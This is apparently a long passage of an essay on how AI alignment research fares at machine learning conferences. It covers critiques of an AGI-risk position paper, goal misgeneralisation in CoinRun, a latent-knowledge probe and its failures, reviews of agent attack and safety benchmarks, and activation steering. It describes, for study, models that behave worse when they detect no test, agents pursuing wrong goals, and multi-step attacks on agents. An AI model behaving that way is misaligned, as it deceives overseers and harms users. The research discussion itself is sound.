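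Wrong premises can also waste years of research. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an alignment researcher writes that "thousands of hours" were misdirected into proving theorems about power-seeking because of a mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. The researcher also argues that years of speculation based on confused ideas left a list of problems that later researchers tried to fit to deep learning. The researcher still worries about some dangers from AI, so this criticism doesn't come from someone who rejects the whole subject. Reviewers who demand evidence early may prevent some such waste.

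The sympathetic essayist found a specific gap in the paper. Ngo and colleagues argue that more capable policies will learn some "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales or in unprecedented situations. They point to humans, who evolved to seek approval from a small group and now sometimes seek it from the whole world. They also expect developers to train AI systems for broad work such as running companies.

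The essayist replies that humans are a single example, and that a system with a broad job need not want unlimited power. Someone who wants to be a good father needs money, but only up to a point. An AI system that wants to make Walmart profitable might plan and compete much as a human executive does, without trying to take over the world. To show that catastrophe would follow, the authors would need a theory of why modest goals grow into unlimited ones. The essayist still thinks the paper is good and deserves serious academic discussion.

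This criticism is more useful to an author than the word "speculative" because it identifies the unsupported premise. The author can supply a mechanism, weaken the conclusion or test whether training on longer tasks produces broader goals. The friendly forum reader had found almost the same part of the argument least convincing in 2022. If a paper's supporters say which step of its argument they doubt, hostile reviewers will probably object to that step or an earlier one.

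The SneerClub post contains the harshest version of the objection. Its writer regards the LessWrong community's beliefs as a religious mythology drawn from science fiction, and thinks Ngo rewrote them in machine learning terms so that educated professionals would accept them. In the writer's view, publication at ICML would have given them the authority of the field's elite. The writer quotes ICML's criteria, which allow theoretical or empirical papers, and concludes that this paper was neither.

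The post is insulting, but it raises a reasonable worry. Technical vocabulary and a long list of citations can make an argument look better tested than it is, and people outside the field may take acceptance as an endorsement of the conclusion. The writer is right that Ngo set out to translate older arguments into the terms of deep learning, and Ngo was open about it. But translation can also make an argument easier to test. It is easier to investigate whether a network represents outcomes and plans towards them than whether a superintelligence would want power.

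The appeal to ICML's criteria is weaker. Under the criteria the post quotes, conferences should judge results on whether authors have "objectively established" them "and/or their potential for scientific and technological impact". The verdict Ngo reports seems to echo the first criterion. A paper could qualify under the second, although reviewers would still have to judge how likely the impact was.

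### Why waiting may be worse

Ngo and colleagues answer the objection in advance, in a short section on pre-formal conjectures, their term for claims about things nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalised. They accept that such claims call for caution, then give three reasons for making them anyway. Researchers can't verify the reliability of present neural networks, which are effectively black boxes, so they have to rely more on informal analysis. New behaviours can emerge with little warning as models grow. Fast progress, driven partly by developers already using AI to write code and design chips, also leaves less time to respond.

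These reasons work best as an argument about timing. Suppose a defence takes five years to develop, and the first clear example of the danger appears two years before serious harm. Researchers who wait for that example will finish three years late. If the example appears ten years before the harm, they lose little by waiting and gain a real system to study. The case for early work therefore depends on whether the research would take longer than the warning period, and nobody knows the length of either with much confidence. An author who expects a short warning should explain why, because much of the argument depends on that premise.

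Cryptographers publish defences against large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet. This precedent supports publishing work about future systems in general, but the cryptographers' concern is better supported. They have a proof that such a computer would break widely used forms of encryption, while Ngo and colleagues have no comparable result about AGI.

A successful argument about timing justifies doing the work now, but not publishing it at a conference, since alignment researchers could continue on the forums. Conference publication is justified only if the people best able to test the claims attend conferences and don't read forum posts. That seems plausible for this paper, which is addressed to them, but less plausible for a paper whose next steps would interest only people already working on alignment.

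Much then depends on what acceptance certifies. Reviewers can check that a position paper defines its terms, reports other people's experiments accurately and marks where it extrapolates. If readers take acceptance to mean only that the paper passed these checks, ICLR vouched only for what its reviewers could examine. The SneerClub writer assumes that readers will take acceptance as approval of the forecast, and is surely right about some of them. Authors can reduce this misunderstanding with almost no effort by labeling the work a "position paper" in the abstract.

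### Choosing between a future danger and a present failure

An author who wants to argue the long-term case in full can follow Ngo and colleagues, who assume one specific way developers might build AGI. In their scenario, developers pretrain a model on large amounts of data, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward. They also assume, for simplicity, that training stops before deployment. A reader who thinks AGI will be built differently can see which steps of the argument no longer follow. But the argument takes up the whole paper, and a group with a method and experiments to report has perhaps half a page for motivation.

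A research group whose concern reviewers call speculative can usually state its motivation as a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, with which abilities and under which conditions. The group might assume that a language model can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves worse in ordinary use, and that its developer can read the model's internal activity but can't recognise the bad behaviour from its answers. A reviewer can then dispute a specific assumption. The group can also say which assumptions it has demonstrated in current models and which it only expects to hold later.

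A second option is to begin with a failure that anyone can reproduce, so that the motivation doesn't depend on a forecast. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a policy earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the policy still competently collected keys it had no use for. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A more familiar failure is that language models trained on human feedback sometimes match their answers to a user's stated views regardless of the truth.

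The disadvantage is that reviewers will then judge the method by how well it repairs the present failure. More varied training data might stop the policy from collecting useless keys, and a method designed for systems that people can't supervise will look needlessly complicated by comparison. The present failure may also differ from the feared one in the respect that matters. The key-collecting policy had no information about supervisors and deceived nobody. An author who presents it as a small version of deliberate deception is speculating again, with less support than before.

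A small 2022 study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns provides some evidence on which framing appeals to machine learning researchers. They showed introductory texts and talks on AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each item, and how informative it was. They tended to prefer technical material written for a machine learning audience, usually by a machine learning researcher. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt did best. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who argue more directly that AI could escape human control, did worst. In their comments, participants disliked an emphasis on existential risk or fear and asked for material that was realistic and not "speculative".

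This is only limited evidence for citing a present failure, because the items differed in content as well as style. As one forum reader pointed out, Steinhardt barely mentions alignment in those posts and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so participants may have liked them because there was less to disagree with. Gates's own talk, which deals with alignment and existential risk throughout, also came near the top. It reports what machine learning researchers think about these subjects, including their counterarguments, which may be why an audience of such researchers liked it.

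The study had 28 participants, all of whom had chosen to take part. Even with a random sample of that size, a percentage would have a margin of error of up to about 19 points either way. The participants also did not judge a submission against a conference's criteria. Someone might think a paper is sound despite disliking an essay on the same subject, or enjoy the essay and reject the paper for weak experiments. The study is a reason to write the introduction in technical terms and address the reader's likely objections, but it can't be used to estimate how reviewers would score either framing.

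It also started an argument about honesty. Some forum readers worried that alignment researchers would begin to choose arguments because they were persuasive rather than true. Others thought it fair to begin with claims the audience could readily accept, provided that everything was true. One reader argued that time was too short for such scruples, and another replied that people recruited with misleading arguments were unlikely to do good alignment research. For a conference paper, it seems right to begin with true claims that reviewers will readily accept. Authors may leave out their long-term reasons if the present failure justifies the paper by itself. If it doesn't, reviewers need those reasons to judge the work.

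### Dividing the case between a paper and a companion post

Burns had already tried a third option in his own research, giving the near-term case in a paper and the long-term case in a companion post. The paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by Burns, Ye and colleagues, was accepted at ICLR 2023. Its abstract opens with problems in existing training methods. A model that learns to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and a model that learns to produce highly rated text may make errors that the raters can't detect. Neither problem depends on a forecast about AGI. Burns and his colleagues didn't hide their interest in alignment, though, and listed "AI alignment" and "AI safety" among the paper's keywords.

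They propose to look for the answer to a yes-no question inside the model instead of trusting what it writes. Their method, called Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. It feeds both to the model and records the model's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. A simple linear classifier, or probe, then assigns each statement a probability of being true. No one tells the probe the right answers. It learns by minimising

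(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the two probabilities. The first term is small when they add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. By itself it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards it for making one of the probabilities small. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 incurs a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 and 0.5.

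Burns and colleagues report that the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten question-answering datasets. It also halved the models' sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers. A reviewer with no view about AGI can assess these results.

In the companion post, Burns explained his motivation. People can supervise a model by labelling its answers as long as they know the right ones, but their labels become unreliable once the model knows things they don't. A method that never used human labels might carry over to such a model more smoothly. Burns argued that a future language model would probably represent whether a statement is true, and described how researchers might find that representation. He also described problems, including that a probe could find some other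 feature that behaves like truth, such as what a person would believe. These arguments would have been hard to defend in a conference paper, and the experiments didn't depend on them.

Dividing the discussion between the paper and the post worked well for the motivation but less well for the limitations. In the post, but not in the paper, Burns discussed the possibility that the probe had found something other than truth. Later researchers showed that this was a serious concern. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found signs that the probe could respond to which of the two statements contained the positive label, a difference the method was supposed to remove.

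Farquhar, Varma and colleagues went further in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proving that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency condition. For example, a probe could give the yes statement a probability of 1 and the no statement 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would be exactly zero, although the probe would have learned nothing about truth. They also found that the method did no better than other ways of grouping activations without labels. The paired statements seem to explain most of the method's success, more than the consistency condition that the original paper emphasised.

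The evaluation was also more generous than it first appears. The method separates statements into two classes but doesn't identify which class is true, so for each test set the authors used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. A probe that is right 40% of the time therefore scores 60%, and no probe can score below 50%, whereas the competing methods could. The authors disclosed this in one sentence and discussed a possible remedy in an appendix. But choosing the better assignment requires some labelled answers, which weakens the claim to have used no supervision.

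Some alignment researchers later concluded that the paper had overstated its results and that their own community had overrated them further. They still credited it with bringing the idea to a wider audience and showing that a simple experiment could make progress on a problem many had considered out of reach. ICLR's reviewers had accepted the paper, so its link to alignment didn't prevent publication. The long-term motivation may have made sympathetic readers less critical, because they badly wanted a working method for finding out what a model really knows.

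The group with the detector can move its argument about future systems to a companion post, as Burns did, if the experiments are worth reading without it. The paper still has to include anything that affects how a reader should interpret the results, such as the possibility that the detector might be responding to the wording of the test prompts.

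## Showing that the idea is new to machine learning

Even if the group with the detector convinces its reviewers that the problem matters, a reviewer can recommend rejection because the detector seems to add little to existing work on spotting unusual behaviour in neural networks. "Limited novelty" can refer to several different complaints, and answering one may not address the others.

### Three objections under one label

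Sometimes the reviewer means that the method already exists. Suppose the detector is a classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, and the reviewer remembers a similar classifier for spotting corrupted images. The group should write out both procedures and look for the first step at which they differ. If they find no difference, they should credit the older method and claim only that it catches a failure nobody had tried it on. If they find one, they need to show that the difference changes the results, which usually means running the older method too. Replying that the earlier work wasn't about alignment doesn't answer an objection to the method.

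A reviewer may instead accept that the method is new but say that the phenomenon is known under another name. For the detector, that name would probably be distribution shift, the general term for what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data. To answer this objection, the group needs a case in which the two descriptions lead to different predictions. If distribution shift fully explained the model's behaviour, the model should behave worse as requests become less familiar. The group thinks it behaves worse whenever nothing suggests a test, even on familiar requests. They could send the model the same requests with and without signs of a test and compare its behaviour. If they can't find such a case, they should use the older name.

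The remaining complaint is that the paper only combines known parts. This is often true, and the authors lose little by admitting it, since ICML counts a well-reasoned combination as original. But they have to show that the combination achieves something its parts don't. If the detector consists of a classifier and an anomaly score, the group can test it with each removed in turn. If the classifier alone catches the same cases, a reviewer will reasonably ask why the anomaly score is there. Saying that nobody has combined these parts before is a poor defence because the same is true of most possible combinations.

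### A rejected paper and an accepted one

Jin describes two anonymised papers whose reviewers made complaints of this kind. Paper D proposed a defence for language models. Reviewers said that its core technical components were extensions of existing paradigms, and the area chair treated this as a reason for rejection. So were two complaints about the evidence. The authors had compared their defence with only a few others, and had tested it on only two language models. (The fourth decisive concern was about the review process.)

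Paper F presented attacks on AI agents and a benchmark for them. Reviewers said the attacks were not clearly and significantly different from prior work, and that the paper mostly packaged known ideas. Jin's record lists the complaint about packaging as major, but the area chair accepted it as a limitation and the conference accepted the paper.

A defence is useful only if it works better than the alternatives in some respect, so without the missing comparisons, reviewers could not tell whether Paper D's small technical changes achieved anything. An attack built from familiar parts can still show that deployed agents are vulnerable, and other researchers can use a benchmark even if none of its attacks is original. This difference might explain why the area chair was more lenient with Paper F.

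But Paper F had other weaknesses. Reviewers wanted more support for its use of language models as judges, and doubted a threat model that involved platforms as large as the BBC. The papers also had different area chairs, or at least different reviewers, and in the NeurIPS experiments two committees often disagreed about the same paper. Under Jin's definitions, no concern about an accepted paper can count as decisive, which adds to the contrast. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered.

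Jin also ran AI reviewing systems on both papers. One called Paper D's novelty limited because it used standard projected gradient descent, a common optimisation method that keeps its solution within set bounds. Two made similar complaints about Paper F, although the conference accepted it. It seems easier to notice that a paper resembles earlier work than to judge how much the resemblance matters. Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *ReviewerToo*, where AI reviewers tested on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions covered the literature well but struggled to assess methodological novelty. Authors can make novelty easier to judge, for human reviewers too, by naming the closest earlier work and explaining what follows from the difference.

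### An agent that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal

The experiment with keys and boxes in the previous section comes from *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), which is open to the objection about names. The paper demonstrated goal misgeneralisation before the phenomenon had that name. Alignment researchers had discussed the possibility on the forums for some time, and many thought it obvious. Koch, Langosco and colleagues wanted to convince machine learning researchers, especially those who study distribution shift, with actual examples.

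Their clearest example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded for reaching a coin at the far right, past enemies and obstacles. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a route. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

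A specialist in distribution shift could easily find this familiar. An image classifier that has seen cows only in Alpine pastures will typically fail to recognise a cow on a beach, presumably because it relied partly on the grass. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Koch and colleagues themselves call this a type of out-of-distribution failure, and they attribute such failures in general to spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere.

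They add a distinction between two results of the same cause. An agent that loses its skills in a new environment can cause accidents, but only through incompetence. An agent that keeps its skills can use them to pursue the wrong goal, and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The total reward doesn't show which has happened, because an agent that falls into a pit and one that runs past the coin both earn nothing.

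The authors therefore counted the two outcomes separately, recording a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck and a failure of objective if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of cases, and tested them all with the coin placed randomly. Failures of objective became less common as training became more varied. A forum reader pointed out that random placement in just 2% of cases cut failures of objective to about a third, while failures of capability became more frequent. This is good evidence for keeping the categories apart, since more varied training would probably reduce both if they were the same failure.

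The slides for the later ICML presentation of the work also showed an agent whose capabilities failed because the contrast of its picture had changed. Moving the coin and changing the contrast are both distribution shifts, but when the coin moves, the agent competently goes to the wrong place, whereas when the contrast changes, it stops playing well. A reviewer who says "this is just distribution shift" is right about the cause but leaves out this difference in how the agent fails.

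The argument also depends on what counts as a goal. Koch and colleagues define the failure as occurring when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of it in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. Without some restriction, one could invent an R′ for any agent, even one that moves at random, by rewarding whatever it does. Koch and colleagues borrow a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. They admit this is informal, and a sceptic might say that "go right" is a habit rather than a goal.

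Another of their experiments is easier to attack. They trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent was wrong only if its designers wanted gems. A reviewer could fairly call this an ambiguous task. The training in CoinRun was ambiguous too, as the authors acknowledge, but there the reward was still the coin, and the agent was clearly competent even as it missed it. The group with the detector would likewise do best to lead with an example that the older description fits poorly, even if another is more dramatic.

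### What the new name changed

ICML accepted the work for its 2022 conference under the title *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). This is probably the earlier ICML paper on misgeneralised goals that Ngo mentioned. ICML's 2021 programme had listed a version by Langosco and Sharkey under the old title.

The term "objective robustness" came from the alignment forums and was awkward for outsiders, because in machine learning "objective" usually means the function that training optimises. In CoinRun, that function was exactly what the designers intended, and the trouble was in what the agent learned from it. "Goal misgeneralization" describes that more directly. The abstract also became more concrete. The 2021 version contrasted the new failure with agents that don't do anything useful, but gave no example. The 2022 version described an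 agent that might competently avoid obstacles but navigate to the wrong place, and said that earlier research had typically studied agents that fail to do anything sensible.

Langosco and colleagues kept the connection to older research. In ICML's listing, they still call the phenomenon "a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure", and robustness is among the paper's keywords. A later version of the preprint also cites work on shortcut learning, in which networks rely on cues that work only in familiar conditions, and on underspecification, in which models that do equally well in development behave differently in use. An early reference list doesn't include work on either topic. ICML's reviewers may not have seen some of the later preprint's additions, because one of its authors, Laurent Orseau, joined after the deadline for adding authors.

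The change of name probably made the claim easier to understand, but nobody outside the process can tell whether it affected ICML's decision to accept the paper. The reviews don't appear to be public, and neither does any account from the authors about how the reviewing went. The acknowledgements credit the new term to Rohin Shah, who had also advised the project, and don't mention a reviewer's request.

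Other researchers soon used the category, which is some evidence that it was more than a new label. Another group extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning and found further examples. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) then investigated which subtle features of an environment lead an agent to pursue one goal over another. The paper appeared at a workshop on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a field that builds agents that receive a goal as part of their input. Krueger had also co-written the ICML paper, so a member of the original team was again presenting the phenomenon in new terms for a different audience. This may attract people with useful methods, but it also gives later researchers another term to search for.

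### How much novelty reviewers should demand

The best argument for a strict standard is that it catches rediscovery. Authors who don't know the older name for their problem also don't know what other people have tried. Koch and colleagues connected their agents to research on distribution shift and found a possible remedy in methods that look for features that stay reliable across many environments. Their own result with more varied coin positions also supports this approach. They found another parallel in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. Researchers in that field already knew that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and that observing the agent in different environments can help distinguish between those rewards. A reviewer who insists on such connections may save the authors much work.

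Alignment authors need to check for earlier machine learning work more than most, because much of their vocabulary comes from posts that cite other posts. Even activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, had forerunners in machine learning. Authors who search for their own terms are unlikely to find such work. The software that Sahu and colleagues tested generates its literature searches from the manuscript, so those searches probably use the same terms. It is safer to describe the phenomenon in a sentence without special terms, search for that, and ask a specialist in the nearest field what they would call it.

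Replications would also do badly under a strict standard of novelty. Koch and colleagues took a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, put it in their altered levels, and found that it ignored the coin too. This made it less likely that the failure came from a peculiarity of their own training. A forum reader then noticed that the published agent had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test was more unfamiliar to it than Koch and colleagues had realised. Both the check and the correction are useful to anyone who wants to rely on the result, but neither contains a new idea.

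Negative results have a similar problem. The researchers who tested Burns's method for finding latent knowledge in a model were examining someone else's proposal, and much of their work's value was in showing where it failed. If conferences reject such papers as derivative, other groups will keep building on methods that don't work. Old tools can also be a good choice for safety. If a well-understood optimiser protects a model as well as a new one, developers have good reason to prefer the older one, because they know more about how it can fail.

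A demand for novelty can encourage authors to give a known phenomenon a new name and leave out the old one, because they expect reviewers to reject it otherwise. This is the practice the demand is supposed to prevent. Reviewers remove the incentive if they would accept a paper showing that a known problem also occurs in a new setting, with worse consequences.

Reviewers should be strict about whether authors have found and credited the closest earlier work, and much less strict about how far the paper departs from it. A reviewer who calls an idea old should name the earlier paper, as NeurIPS already asks, so that the authors can check whether it contains their result. Authors who find their method in an older paper should say so in the introduction, and base their claim on what happened when they used it.

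## Supplying baselines and a convincing evaluation

Reviewers who accept that the group's problem matters and that its detector is new still have to decide whether the detector works and whether a simpler check would have caught the same cases. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the bad answers in the group's tests, and searching the same answers for a list of suspicious words catches 88%. The word search is a baseline, and without it nobody can tell how much the detector adds.

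Reviewers can always think of another comparison, and no group can run them all. Authors therefore need to work out which missing experiments could overturn their conclusion and which would only make the paper more complete.

### What sank papers and what only dented them

Several of the decisive concerns Jin describes are about evaluation. One rejected paper included only static baselines and left out adaptive defenses, which change in response to an attack. Suppose an attack gets past a chatbot's fixed filter in 80% of attempts. A defender who has seen a few of these attacks might retrain the filter and cut the rate to 10%. Researchers who claim that the attack threatens real systems need to report the 10%, because real defenders respond. Researchers who propose a defense have the reverse problem, since attackers will adapt to it. The group with the detector should ask a colleague to train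 a model to evade it, and report the result.

Another rejected paper did not measure whether its attack worked from start to finish, so the attack might never have caused real harm. Suppose an attack persuades an agent to open a malicious file 80% of the time, but stealing data takes four more steps, each of which works half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5⁴ = 5% of attempts. Both numbers would be accurate, but only the 5% supports a claim about stolen data.

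An accepted paper drew a similar complaint, that scoring individual steps might not capture the full effect. Jin records the complaint as moderate and resolved in the rebuttal. The summaries are too short to explain why the outcomes differed, but a plausible reason is that the two papers made different claims. Scoring individual steps is fine in a study of how often agents begin a harmful task.

Jin's most severe example is an objection that harmful tasks were worded so explicitly that a simple input filter would catch them all. Jin lists it among the decisive concerns from rejected papers, but the objection may have come from an AI system, and the paper may have been accepted. Jin also quotes an AI-written review with almost the same wording, about a benchmark of 250 harmful tasks in four web environments, and a complaint about having only four web environments appears among the examples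 from accepted papers.

The objection is still a good one. If every harmful request announces its purpose, a developer could block them all with a simple filter, and an agent's willingness to carry them out is little evidence of how it would respond to requests that hide their purpose. Authors can check this by running such a filter on their own tasks and reporting how many get through.

Weak evaluation does not always sink a paper. Paper E, a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, was accepted as a spotlight, a distinction above ordinary acceptance. Its reviewers had pointed out that the language model used to judge the agents' behaviour agreed very poorly with people. Such a judge can distort a comparison even if its mistakes are random. Suppose it recognises 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. An agent that really causes harm in 5% of runs will get a reported rate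 of

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5%

and an agent that causes harm in 10% of runs will get 17%. One agent is twice as dangerous as the other, but the reported rate rises by only about a quarter. Authors who have people label a sample of runs can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the safer agent, that gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. The correction assumes the judge has the same error rates for every agent. It would fail if, for example, the judge were more lenient towards agents that explain themselves politely, so the sample should include runs from each agent.

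Reviewers of Paper E also complained that it covered only one operating system and that its simulations might not reflect real-world risk. The area chair accepted both as limitations.

Paper G, another spotlight, was a benchmark of how well AI systems do AI research. Reviewers said that its tasks were small, taking between a day and a week, and that the paper overclaimed by presenting them as open-ended research engineering. They also noted that the benchmark measured only full automation. An AI system that can do 90% of a project may save a researcher most of the work and still fail every task. Despite these limits, the measurements are useful for tasks of that size. An author can often answer such objections by narrowing a sentence in the abstract.

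Reviewers also thought Paper G's comparison was unfair because participants had unlimited access to the scoring function, which favours whoever can iterate fastest. If each attempt's score includes random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and only the best score counts, luck adds about 2.3 points on average with 5 attempts and about 5.5 with 200. An AI agent that makes 200 attempts would then beat an equally skilled person who makes 5 by about 3 points. Authors can avoid this by scoring the chosen solution again on fresh data, or by giving both sides the same number of attempts.

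An AI reviewer can suggest which experiments might be missing, but authors still have to judge which ones threaten their conclusion. In Jin's tests, the configuration that was best at finding decisive concerns found 68% of those in the rejected papers. But only a third of the objections it treated as decisive matched one that the area chair had also treated as decisive, and on accepted papers it treated 49% of its objections as decisive. It raised 11 supposedly decisive objections to Paper E alone.

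### How activation steering works

Activation steering is a good test case for whether reviewers are right to insist on baselines. It became known among alignment researchers through a forum post that relied mostly on examples. The same researchers later compared it with rival methods, and others have since tested related methods more rigorously.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call their version Activation Addition. It changes what a language model writes without retraining it or editing the user's prompt:

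1. Choose two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". Pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations as they enter a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". The difference is the steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a coefficient that sets the strength of the effect.
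5. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the scaled vector to the activations there, and let the model continue as usual.

Suppose a model had only two activations at that layer. "Love" produces (3, 1) and "Hate" produces (1, 2), so the steering vector is their difference, (2, −1). With a coefficient of 2, it becomes (4, −2). If the user's prompt produces (0.5, 3), adding the scaled vector gives (4.5, 1), and the model continues from there. Suppose also that later layers make affectionate words more likely when the first number exceeds the second. Steering changes the first number minus the second from −2.5 to 3.5, so affectionate words become more likely.

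The team did its early work on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that has 1,600 activations at each token instead of two. The team adds the vector at the start of the prompt, and it also affects later tokens. In one example, the user's text began "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The method needs no labelled data and no training, but someone has to find prompts, a layer and a coefficient that work. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French but did not find one.

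A developer who could turn a model's priorities up or down in this way would have an important tool for alignment. One forum reader called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, though they later ranked training from human feedback higher for what it could make systems do. But Turner told readers that the method might offer anything from superficial changes of style to easy control of a model's priorities, and that he didn't know which was closer to the truth.

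### From examples to rival methods

The post appeared in May 2023, and a preprint titled *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* followed in August. The version that compares the method with rival methods came later. It uses Meta's Llama 3, so it can't be older than April 2024.

| | Forum post, May 2023 | First preprint, August 2023 | Later version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
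| Models | Mainly GPT-2-XL | GPT-2 | GPT-2-XL, OPT and Llama 3 |
| Tasks | Changing the topic, mood or style of a text | Predicting text on a chosen topic; general knowledge | Also reducing toxicity and reversing sentiment |
| Compared with | Mainly the unsteered model | Mainly the unsteered model | Also prompting, FUDGE, PREADD and Air-Decoding |
| Measures | Sample texts and counts of topic words | How well the model predicts text; correct answers | Also toxicity, change of sentiment, fluency and relevance |
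| Main claim | First to steer this way without an optimisation procedure | Control over output without harm to other abilities | State of the art on toxicity and on negative-to-positive sentiment |
| Subramani and colleagues (2022) | Cited as earlier work that searches for vectors | Contrasted as a method that learns its vectors | Credited in the abstract for the steering vector, but not run |

In the later version, the team thanks an anonymous ICML reviewer for "extremely thoughtful comments", so at least one conference reviewer had read the work. The acknowledgement doesn't include what the reviewer asked for, and the team may have added the comparisons unprompted. The preprint also doesn't list a conference that accepted it. The revisions show what the team thought a competitive case needed, but they aren't evidence of what satisfied a committee.

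The tests on GPT-2-XL without a rival method for comparison support a modest claim quite well. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of the model's continuations that contained a wedding-related word from about 2% to over 90%. Counting words can't distinguish a sensible text about a wedding from the word "wedding" repeated, so a second test measured how well the steered model predicted existing text, using a sample of 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. Steering improved the predictions for sentences about weddings and left those for other sentences about as good.

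Their test of other topics is weaker. They generated 100 texts with each vector and 100 without, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each was about the topic. For every topic but art, the share rose by 5 to 20 percentage points. If the unsteered model mentioned a topic in 10% of its texts, a rise of 5 points would be well within the margin of error of about 9 points for samples of this size, while a rise of 20 points would be outside it. The result also depends on the judge, for the same reason as in Paper E.

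### How far the new comparisons support the claims

The toxicity test uses prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and an outside service scores the continuations. Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an older Meta model, and reduced its average score from 0.134 to 0.112. The best competing method on the same model, PREADD, reached 0.122. PREADD compares the model's predictions with and without an extra piece of text and adjusts the next word accordingly. Steering's score was 8% lower, and its text was far more fluent.

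The comparison with prompting is less convincing. Asking OPT to be less toxic raised its toxicity score to 0.200, which is worse than doing nothing. OPT was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so it was a poor choice for this baseline. The baseline results also come from the earlier paper that introduced PREADD, and there is no prompting result for Llama 3. The test therefore doesn't show whether steering works better than an instruction on a modern chatbot, which someone choosing a method would want to know.

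Several numbers mix the effect of the method with that of the model. FUDGE, which uses a trained classifier to favour words likely to lead to the desired kind of text, ran on one version of GPT-2, and Air-Decoding, another competing method, ran on a different version. Unsteered Llama 3 had a toxicity score of 0.114, almost the same as steered OPT, so changing the model did about as much as steering. Steering Llama 3 reduced its toxicity by only 5%, to 0.108.

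The authors also left out a method whose inventors had reported a toxicity of 0.043. They explain that they couldn't reproduce the result, which is a good reason. They add that the method's disfluency score of 54.6 was too high for practical use, but their table includes a version of PREADD with an even higher score of 56.6.

In the sentiment test, each method had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. The results below give the share of continuations with the desired sentiment and a disfluency score, where a higher score means worse text.

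| Method | Positive to negative | Disfluency | Negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, prompting | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
| OPT, Activation Addition | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| OPT, PREADD | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3, Activation Addition | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

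Turner and colleagues write that only one method beats theirs at shifting sentiment from positive to negative, and that its output is much less fluent. That describes PREADD, but FUDGE also beats steered OPT, by 10 points, with almost the same fluency, though its continuations were less relevant to the original review. From negative to positive, the state-of-the-art claim depends on Llama 3, because PREADD does better than steering on OPT (62.4% to 56.4%). Steering raised Llama 3's success rate by 25 points, a larger gain than PREADD achieved on OPT, but nobody ran PREADD on Llama 3, so the table doesn't show which method is better on the newer model.

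Turner and colleagues leave out the most informative baselines. Subramani and colleagues had also steered a language model by adding a vector to its activations, but they needed a separate optimisation for each vector. Turner and colleagues present avoiding that step as their advance, yet they compare the two methods only in a table of related work. They could have given both methods the same task and reported how long each took and how well it worked. They also decline to compare with finetuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, because they were interested in lighter methods. That is a fair limit on the claim, but a developer who only cares about results would still want the comparison.

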